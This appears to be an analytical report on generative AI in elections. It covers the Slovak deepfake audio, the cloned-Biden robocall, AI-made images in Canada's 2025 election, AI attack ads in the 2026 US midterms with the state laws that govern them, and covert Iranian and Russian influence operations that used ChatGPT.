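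*Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) traced the clip to a private Telegram account called "Gabika Ha", but no further. Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister with pro-Kremlin views, forwarded it from that account to his own channel just after noon, where it drew about 13,000 views. Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on Facebook around three o'clock and got about 50,000. Robert Barca, a fact-checker at the news agency AFP, put the total at more than 100,000 views.

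Both Šimečka and Tódová's newspaper denied that the clip was genuine. The police issued a warning about an hour after Marček's post, and AFP published its fact-check before ten that evening. Facebook labelled the clip as false the same day, but Telegram left it up. Many accounts of the case wrongly say the clip went unanswered because Slovak law bans media discussion of election developments in the last two days before a vote. The ban may still have kept the denials out of broadcasts that would have reached more people.

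The data analyst Josef Šlerka confirmed that the clip was fake but could not determine how its makers had produced it. Two good mimics could perhaps have made something similar, especially since the sound was so bad. AI probably helped by removing the need to find such mimics.

### Whether the clip decided the election

Smer won by 23% to 18%. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) was one of several articles that credited the clip with swinging the result. This belief rests largely on the idea that Šimečka had been ahead. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) reject the claim in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, but even they write that he lost "despite leading in the polls". The last polls from seven firms, all finished before the clip appeared, do not support that idea.

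| Polling firm | Dates in September | Smer | Progressive Slovakia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 25–26 | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Focus | 22–26 | 18.0% | 16.6% |
| AKO | 20–26 | 17.7% | 18.0% |
| Ipsos | 22–25 | 20.6% | 19.8% |
| SANEP | 17–25 | 22.6% | 16.1% |
| NMS | 21–24 | 19.4% | 19.7% |
| Polis Slovakia | 16–20 | 24.4% | 15.1% |
| Average | | 20.4% | 17.8% |
| Election result | 30 | 23.0% | 18.0% |

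Smer led in five of the seven polls, and Progressive Slovakia's lead in the other two was 0.3 points. Reuters (2023) reasonably described the race as a dead heat. In the election, Progressive Slovakia's vote share almost exactly matched its average in these polls. If the clip drove away many of Šimečka's supporters, others must have replaced them.

Smer did beat its polling average, by 2.6 points. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues that the clip brought disenchanted voters out for Fico, but calls its analysis speculative. The same gap would appear if the polls had missed some of Fico's supporters all along. A better argument for the clip's influence is that Progressive Slovakia had been rising, by 2.6 points in a week according to Ipsos, and the polls cannot rule out that it would have overtaken Smer without the clip.

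Two exit polls put Progressive Slovakia ahead on election night, which added to the impression of a stolen victory. But exit polls survey people who have already voted, so their answers would reflect any late change of mind. De Nadal and Jančárik more plausibly suggest that the polls were wrong because distrustful Fico supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters.

The margin was also large compared with the clip's known audience. Smer won by about 148,000 votes, so at least 74,000 people would have had to switch from Progressive Slovakia to Smer to produce that lead. That is nearly three-quarters of the 100,000 recorded views, some of which were surely repeats or came from people who would never have voted for Šimečka. The count leaves out chain emails and private messages, but the clip would still have had to persuade an extraordinary share of its audience. A much smaller effect could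 have mattered to the coalition talks. The nationalist SNS, which joined Fico's government, cleared the 5% threshold by only about 19,000 votes, though nobody has shown that the clip won it those votes.

De Nadal and Jančárik attribute Fico's victory to conditions that long predated the clip. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government, many felt close to Russia, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation. The clip confirmed a suspicion many people already had, which made it easier to believe but probably meant it changed fewer minds. The two researchers still warn that private messaging hides how far a fake travels, and that politicians can spread one while claiming to believe it is real.

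### The cloned Biden voice in New Hampshire

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, residents received automated calls in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The calls told them to "save your vote for the November election", falsely implying that they could not vote in both elections. The *Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire puts the number of calls at about 10,000 and says they targeted likely Democratic voters.

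Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted organising the calls. He had paid a New Orleans magician $150 for the recording. The magician said it took 20 minutes and cost $1 to make (Tuquero, 2024, *‘Not the AI election’*). An impressionist could have recorded the same message, so AI mainly saved Kramer the trouble and expense of finding one. He still needed telephone companies to deliver the message.

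There is no good evidence that the calls stopped anyone from voting. Three recipients who later sued had recognised that the call was fake and voted anyway, but people who sue over a call are not typical of those who received it. Biden, who was not on the ballot, won through write-in votes.

### The ruling on AI voices and the cases against Kramer

On 8 February the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) released a ruling that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. The FCC (2024) announced in a headline that it had made such voices in robocalls illegal. *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), a law firm's client note, points out that the ruling only places AI voices under the existing restrictions on artificial and prerecorded voices. Those restrictions generally require the recipient's prior consent for calls to a home.

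In its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), the FCC fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act rather than under this ruling, because the calls displayed a false number and he had intended to cause harm. The FCC could have imposed the same penalty if a human mimic had made the recording. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, settled for $1 million. Telecompetitor (2024) reports that the company also agreed to stricter checks on its customers and on the numbers they display. Such checks could stop a call before anyone hears it, whether the voice is AI-generated or human.

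New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer on 11 felony charges of voter suppression and 11 lesser charges of impersonating a candidate. He testified that he had wanted to warn the public about AI. His lawyers argued that the Democratic Party had not sanctioned the primary, so it was a meaningless straw poll and the voter-suppression law did not apply. They also said that the message never named Biden and that he was not a declared candidate in the primary. None of these arguments depended on whether the voice was artificial. In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer on all counts (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*).

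The three voters and the League of Women Voters, a non-partisan civic group, fared better in a civil case, which requires less proof. Kramer never responded, so the court treated their factual claims as true. A magistrate judge's *Report and Recommendation* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, 2025) proposed $2,500 for each voter under federal robocall law and state election law, tripled to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly. In November 2025 the court ordered him to pay and barred him from similar conduct nationwide.

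The League called the decision a critical precedent, according to the Associated Press' *Political Consultant Defies Court Order in Lawsuit Over AI Robocalls*. The precedent is weak because nobody argued the other side. The robocall law also covers prerecorded human voices, so even in this case the plaintiffs did not need the FCC's ruling on AI. Kramer said he would pay neither the voters nor the FCC.

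### Romania and the wider record of 2024

In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider, unexpectedly came first. The evidence that the authorities published concerned coordinated accounts and paid promotion on TikTok, while AI's part was small or unproven. The case is therefore a poor example of a deepfake election, though commentators often mention it alongside Slovakia and New Hampshire. A campaign that wants to make a little-known candidate famous needs people to see him, which doesn't require faking what he says.

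Reviews of the 2024 elections found less AI deception than experts had feared. Tuquero, who reviewed the American campaign, concludes that misinformation relied mostly on older methods, such as text posts, deceptively edited footage and real pictures taken out of context. One Russian operation used an actor in a staged video to accuse Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run. US officials judged in September that AI had not "revolutionized" foreign influence efforts. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, said AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation. That figure includes only the AI content that fact-checkers examined and recognised as AI-made.

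Experts disagreed about the reason. Some thought propagandists did not need AI, because a prominent politician could spread a false claim by repeating it. Others credited new state laws and the safeguards of AI companies, which had refused hundreds of thousands of requests for pictures of candidates. Both explanations could be partly right. The reviews describe the tools and habits of 2024, before openly sponsored deepfake advertisements became a feature of the 2026 US midterms.

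### AI-made images in Canada's 2025 election

Counting fakes across a whole election shows their scale better than famous cases do. For *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2026) collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April 2025, around the vote on 28 April. Their detection software flagged 5.9% of the images as deepfakes, a word they use for any AI-generated image, including cartoons and art. The share that showed a real person doing something false was therefore smaller.

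A second AI model sorted the flagged images by their apparent message. It classed 49.4% as benign or non-political, which the paper calls "most" although it is just under half. The rest included attacks on politicians, conspiracy theories, propaganda and realistic fabricated scenes.

Few people saw the flagged images, which made up 7.9% of the images collected from X but drew only 0.5% of the views. The politically harmful ones drew 0.1%. On average, a flagged image received about one-seventeenth as many views as an unflagged one. Realistic fabrications were less common than most other political types but drew more views.

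How far to trust these figures depends on the detector's mistakes. In a test on 1,057 real and 163 fake images from the same social media data, it correctly classified 99.2% of the real ones and 77.9% of the fakes. If it performed equally well on the full collection, the true share of AI-made images was about 6.6%. Out of every 10,000 images:

- about 660 were AI-made, of which the detector caught 514 and missed 146
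- about 9,340 were real, of which it wrongly flagged 75

The detector would then flag 589 images, or 5.9%. The fakes it missed would outnumber the real images it wrongly flagged, so Livernoche and colleagues are right that their total is probably a little low. But about one flag in eight would be false. That estimate is rough because the detector misjudged only eight or nine real images in the test, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from one in 20 to one in four.

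False flags make up a larger share of all flags where fakes are rare. The detector flagged only 2.2% of images on Bluesky, and if its error rates were the same there, more than a third of those flags would be mistakes. The real difference between X and Bluesky was therefore probably larger than it appears.

The detector flagged 9.2% of images from right-leaning accounts as AI-generated and 3.9% from left-leaning ones. Much of this gap arises because left-leaning accounts were more often on Bluesky, where everyone posted fewer AI images. On X alone, the figures were 9.7% and 6.5%, and on Bluesky, right-leaning accounts had a slightly lower rate than left-leaning ones.

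The detector's errors could make the fakes' share of views look too high or too low. Real pictures draw far more views, so a few popular ones flagged by mistake would inflate the fakes' share. But the fakes it missed may be the most realistic, and people may have looked at those more. Even if every missed fake on X drew as many views as an average picture there, AI-made images would account for only about 2.5% of views. The 0.1% for harmful images is less certain than the 0.5% for all flagged images, because it also depends on the second model's sorting, whose accuracy the paper does not report.

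The low share of views is reassuring about AI images on these three networks, but the study did not cover audio, video or private messages. It would not have counted an audio clip like the Slovak one, which spread through Telegram, Facebook and email.

### The liar's dividend

Fakes can also help politicians who never make one, because they can dismiss genuine evidence as fake. This benefit is called the liar's dividend. Tuquero gives several examples of politicians who tried this. Donald Trump falsely said that a photographed crowd of Harris supporters was AI-generated. Mark Robinson, then North Carolina's lieutenant governor, blamed AI after CNN reported that he had written offensive comments on a pornography forum.

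*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether such claims work. In five experiments in 2021 and 2022, more than 15,000 American adults read about or watched a real scandal in which a politician had made insensitive or embarrassing remarks. The politicians were two Democrats and two Republicans no longer in office, and the researchers made up their responses. In some versions the politician said nothing, while in others he called the story fake, either by stressing that nobody can tell what is true any more or by accusing his opponents of a smear.

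Both kinds of false claim increased support for the politician when the story was a written report. In the first experiment, about 44% of readers opposed the politician when he stayed silent, compared with 32% to 34% when he called the story fake. Support rose even among people who favoured the other party. In the experiment that asked most clearly whether the politician had made the remarks, the share who believed he had fell from 44% to about 35%. Earlier experiments with vaguer questions had found no significant change.

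The claims against video produced no significant gain in support in three of four comparisons. The exception was the accusation against opponents in November 2022, just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been unusually strong. The claims also did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence, although the researchers had expected them to.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from claiming that something was faked. In a separate experiment, claiming that a written story was misinformation won more support than apologising, but its small advantage over a plain denial could have been chance. Politicians denied true stories long before deepfakes, so to show that AI has made lying more effective, researchers would need to find that calling a recording a deepfake works better than simply denying having said the words.

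That may be more likely now than when the experiments were run. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in February 2021 to 8% in November 2022, before realistic video generators became widely available. Schiff and colleagues did not test audio, where a claim that a recording is fake might be more believable because listeners have no face or setting to check.

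## AI-made attack advertisements in the 2026 US midterms

In the 2026 midterm elections, American candidates, parties and political groups put their own names to fabricated footage of opponents and paid to broadcast it, whereas the people behind the Slovak clip and the New Hampshire robocall hid their involvement. AI-made images drew few views in Canada's 2025 election, but a campaign that buys television time does not depend on people sharing its video.

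### The fabricated James Talarico

James Talarico, a Democratic state representative, ran for the US Senate in Texas against Ken Paxton, the state's Republican attorney general. In March the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's campaign arm for Senate races, published an ad in which an AI-generated Talarico read posts from X. Talarico had written the posts but had never filmed himself reading them.

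In June the conservative non-profit Citizens for Sanity posted six ads about Talarico with AI-generated content over several days. *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) compared the ads with his record. In one, he wears an outfit like Julie Andrews's in "The Sound of Music" and sings about changing the sex of other people's children. In another, he is a dishevelled street preacher with a sign that reads "God is nonbinary". The ads appeared on Facebook users' screens roughly 1.4 million times. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Paxton's own campaign later showed Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue on God and gender.

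Talarico made the fakes a campaign issue. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) describes an ad in which he walks through a warehouse full of televisions playing the attacks. He denies supporting sex-change surgery for children and says that "the truth about Ken Paxton is bad enough". Another of his ads, about data centres, included the line "Made by humans, not AI". He won the seat in November.

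None of these attacks strictly needed AI. A narrator could have read out the posts, and an actor in a wig could have played the preacher. Adrian Shelley of the campaign group Public Citizen told Tuquero that such falsehoods used to require a full film studio and still looked fake. That may overstate the earlier expense, but few campaigns could previously have produced a lifelike Talarico. AI therefore made the likeness better and much cheaper. Advertisers still had to buy airtime, which cost more. According to the Wesleyan Media Project (2026), a university research group that tracks political advertising, the Texas race attracted over $112 million of ads between 8 and 27 September. Outside groups paid for 82.5% of that, and Paxton spent almost nothing.

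### When an absurd fake still misleads

Hardly anyone who sees the ad will think that Talarico really sang in a dress, but it can still give viewers a false idea of his politics. It suggests that he wants to change children's sex, though he said in an interview that June that he opposes gender reassignment surgery for minors. A label saying that the video was made with AI does not correct that impression.

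By contrast, a viewer who mistook the footage in the Republican committee's ad for a real recording would still be right that Talarico had written the words. A clear label would remove most of the deception in this ad, though the choice of posts and the invented tone of voice could still mislead.

Other ads mislead in ways that depend little on AI. A Citizens for Sanity ad showed Talarico at the border fence, rolling out a mat that read "Everybody is welcome" while men with guns and tattoos cheered. Talarico had said that the border should have a giant welcome mat and "a lock on the door". Paxton and other critics often quoted the part about the mat and left out the lock, an omission that is just as misleading in an ad made without AI.

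A useful test is therefore what a viewer would still believe about the candidate after learning that the footage was invented. An ad that exaggerates a position he holds is satire, even if it is unfair, while one that gives him a position he rejects makes a false claim, however silly the staging. The crayon ad is harder to classify. Someone who takes the monologue for a real speech is plainly deceived, but someone who spots the fake may still assume that it paraphrases things Talarico has said, and would have to look up his record to find out.

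The philosopher Cailin O'Connor argues in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that seeing a public figure do something bad can leave viewers with negative emotions even if they recognise the ad as synthetic. The same would apply to a hostile cartoon, so this is a reason to expect absurd fakes to have some effect, but a weak reason to treat them differently from other ridicule.

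### From 33 ads to $187 million

The Wesleyan Media Project published the first systematic count in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026). It updated the count in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) and again in mid-October. Greenwood (2026) summarised the mid-October results in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*.

| Date of count | Ads | Spending | Republican share of ads | Republican share of spending | Ads with an AI disclaimer |
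|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | not given | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 83% | 31% |
| 15 October | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 88% | 27% |

Political campaigns spent a final total of $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, according to Deck (2026). Wesleyan researchers had found less than $50,000 in such spending for the 2024 elections.

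The group found AI ads by following news reports and information from AdImpact, a company that tracks advertising, by searching for ads with an AI disclaimer, and by having its own coders watch for AI-made visuals. It used AdImpact's estimates for the cost of running each ad. These methods catch obvious fakes, such as an ad in Maine that showed a Republican candidate for governor holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back, but they easily miss a generated background or voice-over. The group calls its totals an undercount, which must be true of the number of ads that used AI somewhere.

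The totals overstate spending on deepfakes, though, because they include the whole cost of airing any ad made partly with AI, even if the software only replaced stock footage of a handshake. They are also small compared with spending on political advertising as a whole. The Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) put spending for the two parties' Senate candidates at $463 million in the two weeks to 11 October alone, more than three times what AI ads had cost in the whole campaign up to then.

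Some of the growth came from better searching, since the coders had only just started work when the May count appeared. The group may also have looked less hard in 2024, so Deck's figure of a more than 3,000-fold increase should not be taken literally. But the use of AI in ads clearly grew very fast. Of the 33 ads in the May count, 20 had first aired since the beginning of April, and the researchers are very unlikely to have overlooked nine-figure spending two years earlier.

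The falling share of ads with disclaimers is less certain evidence that advertisers changed their behaviour. Searching for disclaimers turns up ads that have them, and the coders would have found more ads without them as they examined more ads. The true share with a disclaimer is probably below 27%, because unlabelled ads are the easiest to miss. In September, the 69% of ads without a disclaimer accounted for 78% of the spending, so advertisers spent more per unlabelled ad than per labelled one.

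Republican advertisers dominated every count. Deck writes that 90% of the ads in the final tally came from Republican-affiliated groups, but that figure probably refers to spending. For the Republican share of ads to rise from 81% of 220 to 90%, the researchers would have needed to find about 200 more ads, all Republican. A rise from 88% to 90% of spending is much more plausible.

Travis Ridout, one of the Wesleyan group's directors, told Rogelberg that Republican voters are more likely to react neutrally or favourably to AI ads because their leaders have promoted the technology. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that the White House set the tone with AI-generated posts that boosted Trump and attacked his critics. The counting method may slightly exaggerate the gap between the parties, since a fake opponent is more noticeable than a generated sunset and Republicans seem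 to have made more ads with fake opponents, but that is unlikely to explain a ratio of nearly seven to one.

### Nearly 13,000 candidates from 2023 to 2025

In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) studied more routine uses of AI. They started with 12,977 candidates for federal, state and city offices between 2023 and 2025, and found 8,171 campaign websites, 4,246 X accounts and 2,076 emails. They used Pangram, a commercial detector, to check the text and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to check the images. They did not examine video, so the study does not cover ads like those in Texas.

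Pangram classified 7.6% of about 30,000 text samples as at least partly AI-written, and GPT-5.4-mini flagged 6.1% of about 105,000 images. The researchers combined these results into a score for each campaign, from 0 (no AI content) to 1 (all AI content). Incumbents scored about 20% lower than challengers. Republicans scored only about 5% higher than Democrats, so the parties differ far less in everyday AI use than in video ads.

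The image figure is much less reliable than it looks. The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini on 340 images that an earlier study had sorted, half of them AI-made. It wrongly flagged about one in ten of the 170 real images (5.2% of all 340). It flagged only 6.1% of the campaigns' images, so at the test's error rate, false alarms alone could account for all of them. Its false alarm rate must have been lower on campaign images than in the test, but how much lower is unknown. The text figure is more reliable because Pangram has a better record of not flagging human writing.

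The average score rose significantly between 2024 and 2025 among candidates for state legislatures and the US House, though not between 2023 and 2024. Some of the increase could come from who was running, because 44 states held regular legislative elections in 2024 and only two did in 2025, when the other legislative candidates ran in special elections. A real increase is still the more likely explanation, given how quickly people took up AI writing tools in those years.

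Candidates almost never disclosed their use of AI. A search of the website text found one disclosure, a general statement that the site contained AI-made content. The researchers also checked 505 X posts with flagged images by hand and found no disclosure from the candidate or the platform. Some of those images were presumably ordinary photographs, which need no label, so this is weaker evidence of non-disclosure than the count suggests. Campaign spending records were a poor substitute for disclosure, because only 129 candidates in the sample had reported paying for AI tools, and most of the tools were for outreach or logistics.

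The paper's abstract and introduction describe its finding on state laws differently. According to the abstract, candidates in states with laws on AI in elections "do not produce measurably less" AI content than others. According to the introduction, they use modestly less in federal races, but not in state or city races. Both statements come from the same analysis, which tested whether candidates used less AI once their own state's law was in force, allowing for differences between states and years. For all offices together, the estimated change was −0.018 on the study's scale (95% confidence interval −0.059 to 0.023), which is compatible with no change. For federal candidates, the estimate was −0.035 (95% confidence interval −0.064 to −0.005), and the interval just excludes zero.

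The abstract gives the fairer summary. The estimate for state offices, −0.026, was close to the federal one but less precise, so there is little reason to think that the laws influenced federal candidates but not state candidates. When researchers test several groups separately, one result can also appear statistically significant by chance. In another of the paper's models, candidates covered by a law used slightly more AI, perhaps because states where campaigns used it heavily were quicker to legislate. Gueorguieva and colleagues say the differences are not evidence that the laws changed anyone's behaviour.

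Most of these laws cover only deceptive content. A candidate who has a chatbot write a page about road repairs breaks none of them. The study counted pages like that, so it can't show whether the laws reduced deepfakes.

### Whether the ads swayed voters

After the election, Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported for NPR that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI. The target's victory does not prove the headline's claim that the ads failed to sway voters, because it does not show how the vote would have gone without them. Commentators on Slovakia made the same mistake when they treated a defeat as proof that a fake had worked.

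Suppose, with invented figures, that Paxton lost by four points. That result could mean the AI ads helped him, if he would have lost by five without them, or hurt him, if he would have lost by two.

Many other factors influenced the Texas race. Paxton had been indicted for securities fraud, though not convicted, and Senate Republican leaders had preferred his rival for the nomination, Senator John Cornyn. Fortune (2026) reported in early September that Talarico and his allies had spent nearly $30 million on ads since May, against less than $3 million on Paxton's side. The balance then reversed. *Trump's first major midterm money move* (Boak, 2026) reported that a group linked to President Trump put in $10 million. In the two weeks to 11 October, pro-Democratic advertisers accounted for only 27% of the $96 million spent on the race. Republicans also had a bad election nationally. Because Republicans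 had bought most of the AI ads, those ads would have coincided with defeats even if the ads had gained them a few votes.

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* offers a general reason to expect a small effect from these ads: voters already see so many political messages that one more, with or without AI, makes little difference. It allows for a stronger effect where voters have little other information. Texans heard about their Senate race constantly, but voters in a mayoral race might see a fake ad before they know anything else about the candidate. Gueorguieva and colleagues mention a candidate for mayor in Louisiana who blamed his defeat partly on a deepfake ad, though losing candidates may not be reliable judges of why they lost.

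Researchers can supply the missing comparison with an experiment in which they choose at random who sees a fake. In 2021 Dobber and colleagues published one with 278 people in the Netherlands, some of whom watched a deepfake of a Christian Democrat politician joking about the crucifixion. They liked him less than those who had not seen it, but thought no worse of his party overall. The deepfake's subject resembles that of Paxton's Bible ad, but the participants answered right after watching and heard no rebuttal, while Texans had weeks to forget the ad and could see Talarico mocking it.

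Later research cited by Gueorguieva and colleagues found that deepfakes are more likely to erode trust in elections and the media than to change how people feel about one candidate. That harm would fall on everyone, including voters for the side that made the fake. Ridout similarly fears that voters will decide to believe nothing and that candidates will spend their time correcting falsehoods. Talarico, for example, used paid airtime to deny being a member of the Chinese Communist Party.

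In an experiment by Matthew Dempsey (2026), also cited in the paper, voters rated a candidate as less authentic and less trustworthy when campaign material was labeled as using AI. Campaigns therefore have a motive to leave the label off unless a law requires it. The harm to the candidate may be small when an outside group runs the ad, because viewers can distrust Citizens for Sanity without distrusting Paxton.

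Democrats hoped for a wider backlash. In a poll that Greenwood reports, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable for a campaign to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said. But people regularly condemn negative advertising in surveys, and campaigns keep paying for it because they think it works. Talarico's win doesn't show that there was a backlash or that the ads had no effect.

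### State laws and the absence of a federal rule

No federal law requires political ads to disclose their use of AI. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reported that Democrats wanted to change this if they won back Congress. In October Representative Shontel Brown proposed that altered or simulated footage of candidates carry either a written disclaimer or an "AI" symbol. Federal law prevents broadcasters from censoring candidates' own ads, but they may turn down ads from outside groups, which paid for most of the advertising in Texas.

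States have been more active. In 2024, PolitiFact counted 16 states with laws on AI in elections. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* counts at least 29 that prohibit or restrict AI in campaign ads, while Greenwood says 30 require some kind of disclaimer. The number depends on which laws are included. Some states ban deceptive fakes, others only require a label, and Colorado also requires deepfakes to carry data on which tool made them and when.

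Most of the laws apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before an election. Texas makes political deepfakes a misdemeanour, but only in the final 30 days. Citizens for Sanity posted its ads in June, almost five months before the vote, so the ban did not apply. A short period restricts less speech and covers the days when a fake is hardest to rebut, as in Slovakia, but it does not protect against an impression that an advertiser builds up over a summer.

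The definitions in these laws are also hard to apply. Oregon's test is whether a reasonable person would get a "materially different understanding or impression" from the altered version than from the original. That suits a doctored clip better than an invented scene, which has no original to compare. The Texas law covers videos made with intent to deceive, and the makers of the singing Talarico video could argue that they expected nobody to believe it. Gueorguieva and colleagues found no court cases that settle which uses these laws cover.

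California has lost a court challenge to two such laws. In 2024 it banned materially deceptive election content near a vote and, in a separate law, required large platforms to remove or label such content. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign ad with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, sued. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down the first law for violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and the second because it conflicted with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. California had also required parodies to carry a label, and the judge had earlier objected that the label would have filled Kohls's entire screen.

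Opponents of these laws argue that political speech deserves the strongest protection, even when it is exaggerated or false, because otherwise officials would decide which attacks on politicians are legal. Paxton was attorney general of Texas while he ran ads against Talarico, and a prosecutor in his position could charge rivals over jokes while ignoring fakes made by allies. Opponents of the laws also prefer that candidates answer falsehoods publicly, as Talarico did.

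Supporters reply that a deepfake differs from an ordinary lie about an opponent because the damaging words seem to come from the opponent himself. A voter who would discount what Paxton says about Talarico has less reason to discount what Talarico seems to say. They can also point out that American political ads already have to state who paid for them, and that a short notice about AI is a similar requirement that still lets the advertiser broadcast the message.

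Requiring a readable label on realistic AI-made footage of a real candidate seems easier to justify than banning it. A label leaves satire legal and requires no official to rule on a candidate's true position. Viewers could have learned from a label that the crayon scene never happened, though not whether the monologue was fair. Relying on public rebuttal is hardest to justify in small races. Talarico had millions of dollars to answer the fakes, but a candidate for mayor may have no advertising budget.

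## Iran's invented reporters and other covert influence operations

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway opinion by people who hide who they are, unlike the American campaigns that put their names to the fakes they broadcast in 2026. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two such operations that had used ChatGPT, one run from Iran and one from Russia. People in the Iranian operation posed as independent journalists, while those in the Russian one ran a research centre.

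### Seven bylines and almost 100 articles

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, with names such as "Ervin B. Hoskins" and "Sophia Gonzalez". According to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026), most of the biographies listed the United States as home, and the operators opened matching social media accounts. They then offered articles on world politics, the Middle East and the conflict between the United States and Iran to small and medium-sized online outlets. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the seven names in about a dozen outlets, dated from July 2025 to October 2026. The count includes republished copies, so the operators may have produced fewer.

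A Jerusalem Post headline called the articles hoaxes. More detailed news reports describe false authors but give no example of an invented event.

Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles, write pitches to editors and draft internal reports. They prompted it mostly in Persian. People still had to decide what to argue, choose the outlets and keep up the false identities, and they apparently also supplied drafts. The outlets then brought the articles to their own readers.

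Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that AI made the language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thinks an Iranian operation would have struggled with this a few years ago. That is plausible, because an editor will probably reject a clumsy article by an unknown writer. But a good translator could have done the same work, so AI may have saved the operators money rather than made the scheme possible. Fluent English doesn't explain why nobody noticed that the writers did not exist. An editor would have had a better chance of finding out by asking to speak to the writer than by looking only at the text.

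It is harder to establish how many people read the articles than how many were published. Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors, according to NBC News, and has since taken down the author pages. At Daily Kos, an American site, one persona did not have to deceive an editor, because it posted in a community section that anyone can join and where staff do not review posts before publication. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers in August, but few of a page's followers read any given article. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) reports that the stories often drew few comments or reactions.

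The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian. More than two dozen series of hostile replies targeted Iran International, a Persian-language television channel based in Britain. Most comments got only a few likes, many of them from the operation's own accounts. In their internal reports, the operators measured success by how many views the posts they had commented on received, a measure OpenAI calls misleading. OpenAI thinks the activity resembled a commercial campaign for hire, and a contractor would have an obvious reason to report results this way to a client. OpenAI could not identify who was behind the operation, so the case does not establish that the Iranian government ran it.

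Once OpenAI had identified the accounts, it could compare their drafts and pitches with what appeared online. One byline, "Michael Harrison", had already become public in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian influence campaign. OpenAI had banned all the accounts by August 2026, yet the latest article appeared in October. It may have been a reprint or a piece an editor had accepted earlier, or the operators may have moved to another tool. The bans did not remove earlier articles, and the Daily Kos posts were still online when NPR published its report.

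### The Russian fronts

The Russian operators worked in Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation there and partly to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. They appear to have used an invented woman called Mia Clark to control the Social Research Center, which described itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The centre recruited local people who interviewed experts and wrote original reports, apparently without knowing that they worked for Russians.

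The operators used ChatGPT mainly for the operation's paperwork, including reports to their superiors, some of which discussed wages, hiring and dismissals. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign content. They did use ChatGPT for fake leaked documents and for scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online.

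During anti-government protests in Bolivia in May, the group released a fake recording of an employee of the state water company. The speaker claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and shut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny the claim. Other fake clips portrayed the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians.

The episode that spread furthest began with an email to schools. The operators said they sent it in May 2026, posing as the education authority in Lima, and told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school held such an event. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested refusing entry to people who professed support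 for Bandera.

In some reports the operators claimed credit for events they had not caused, so their word alone is weak evidence. The press coverage supports at least part of the Bandera story. AI probably mattered little to its success, since anyone who writes Spanish could have written the email in a few minutes. AI mattered more to the investigation, because the reports gave OpenAI a view of the group's internal business. Linvill said the Russians had wanted a shortcut, and it helped get them caught.

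OpenAI had exposed another Russian front about six weeks earlier. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel that listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its members. It published a "sovereignty index" that portrayed Russia favourably. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of texts published elsewhere. One, on migration, appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. The operators in Russia used ChatGPT mainly to produce social media posts promoting the site. A few real people in Israel may also have represented the institute, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators.

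### How investigators grade an operation

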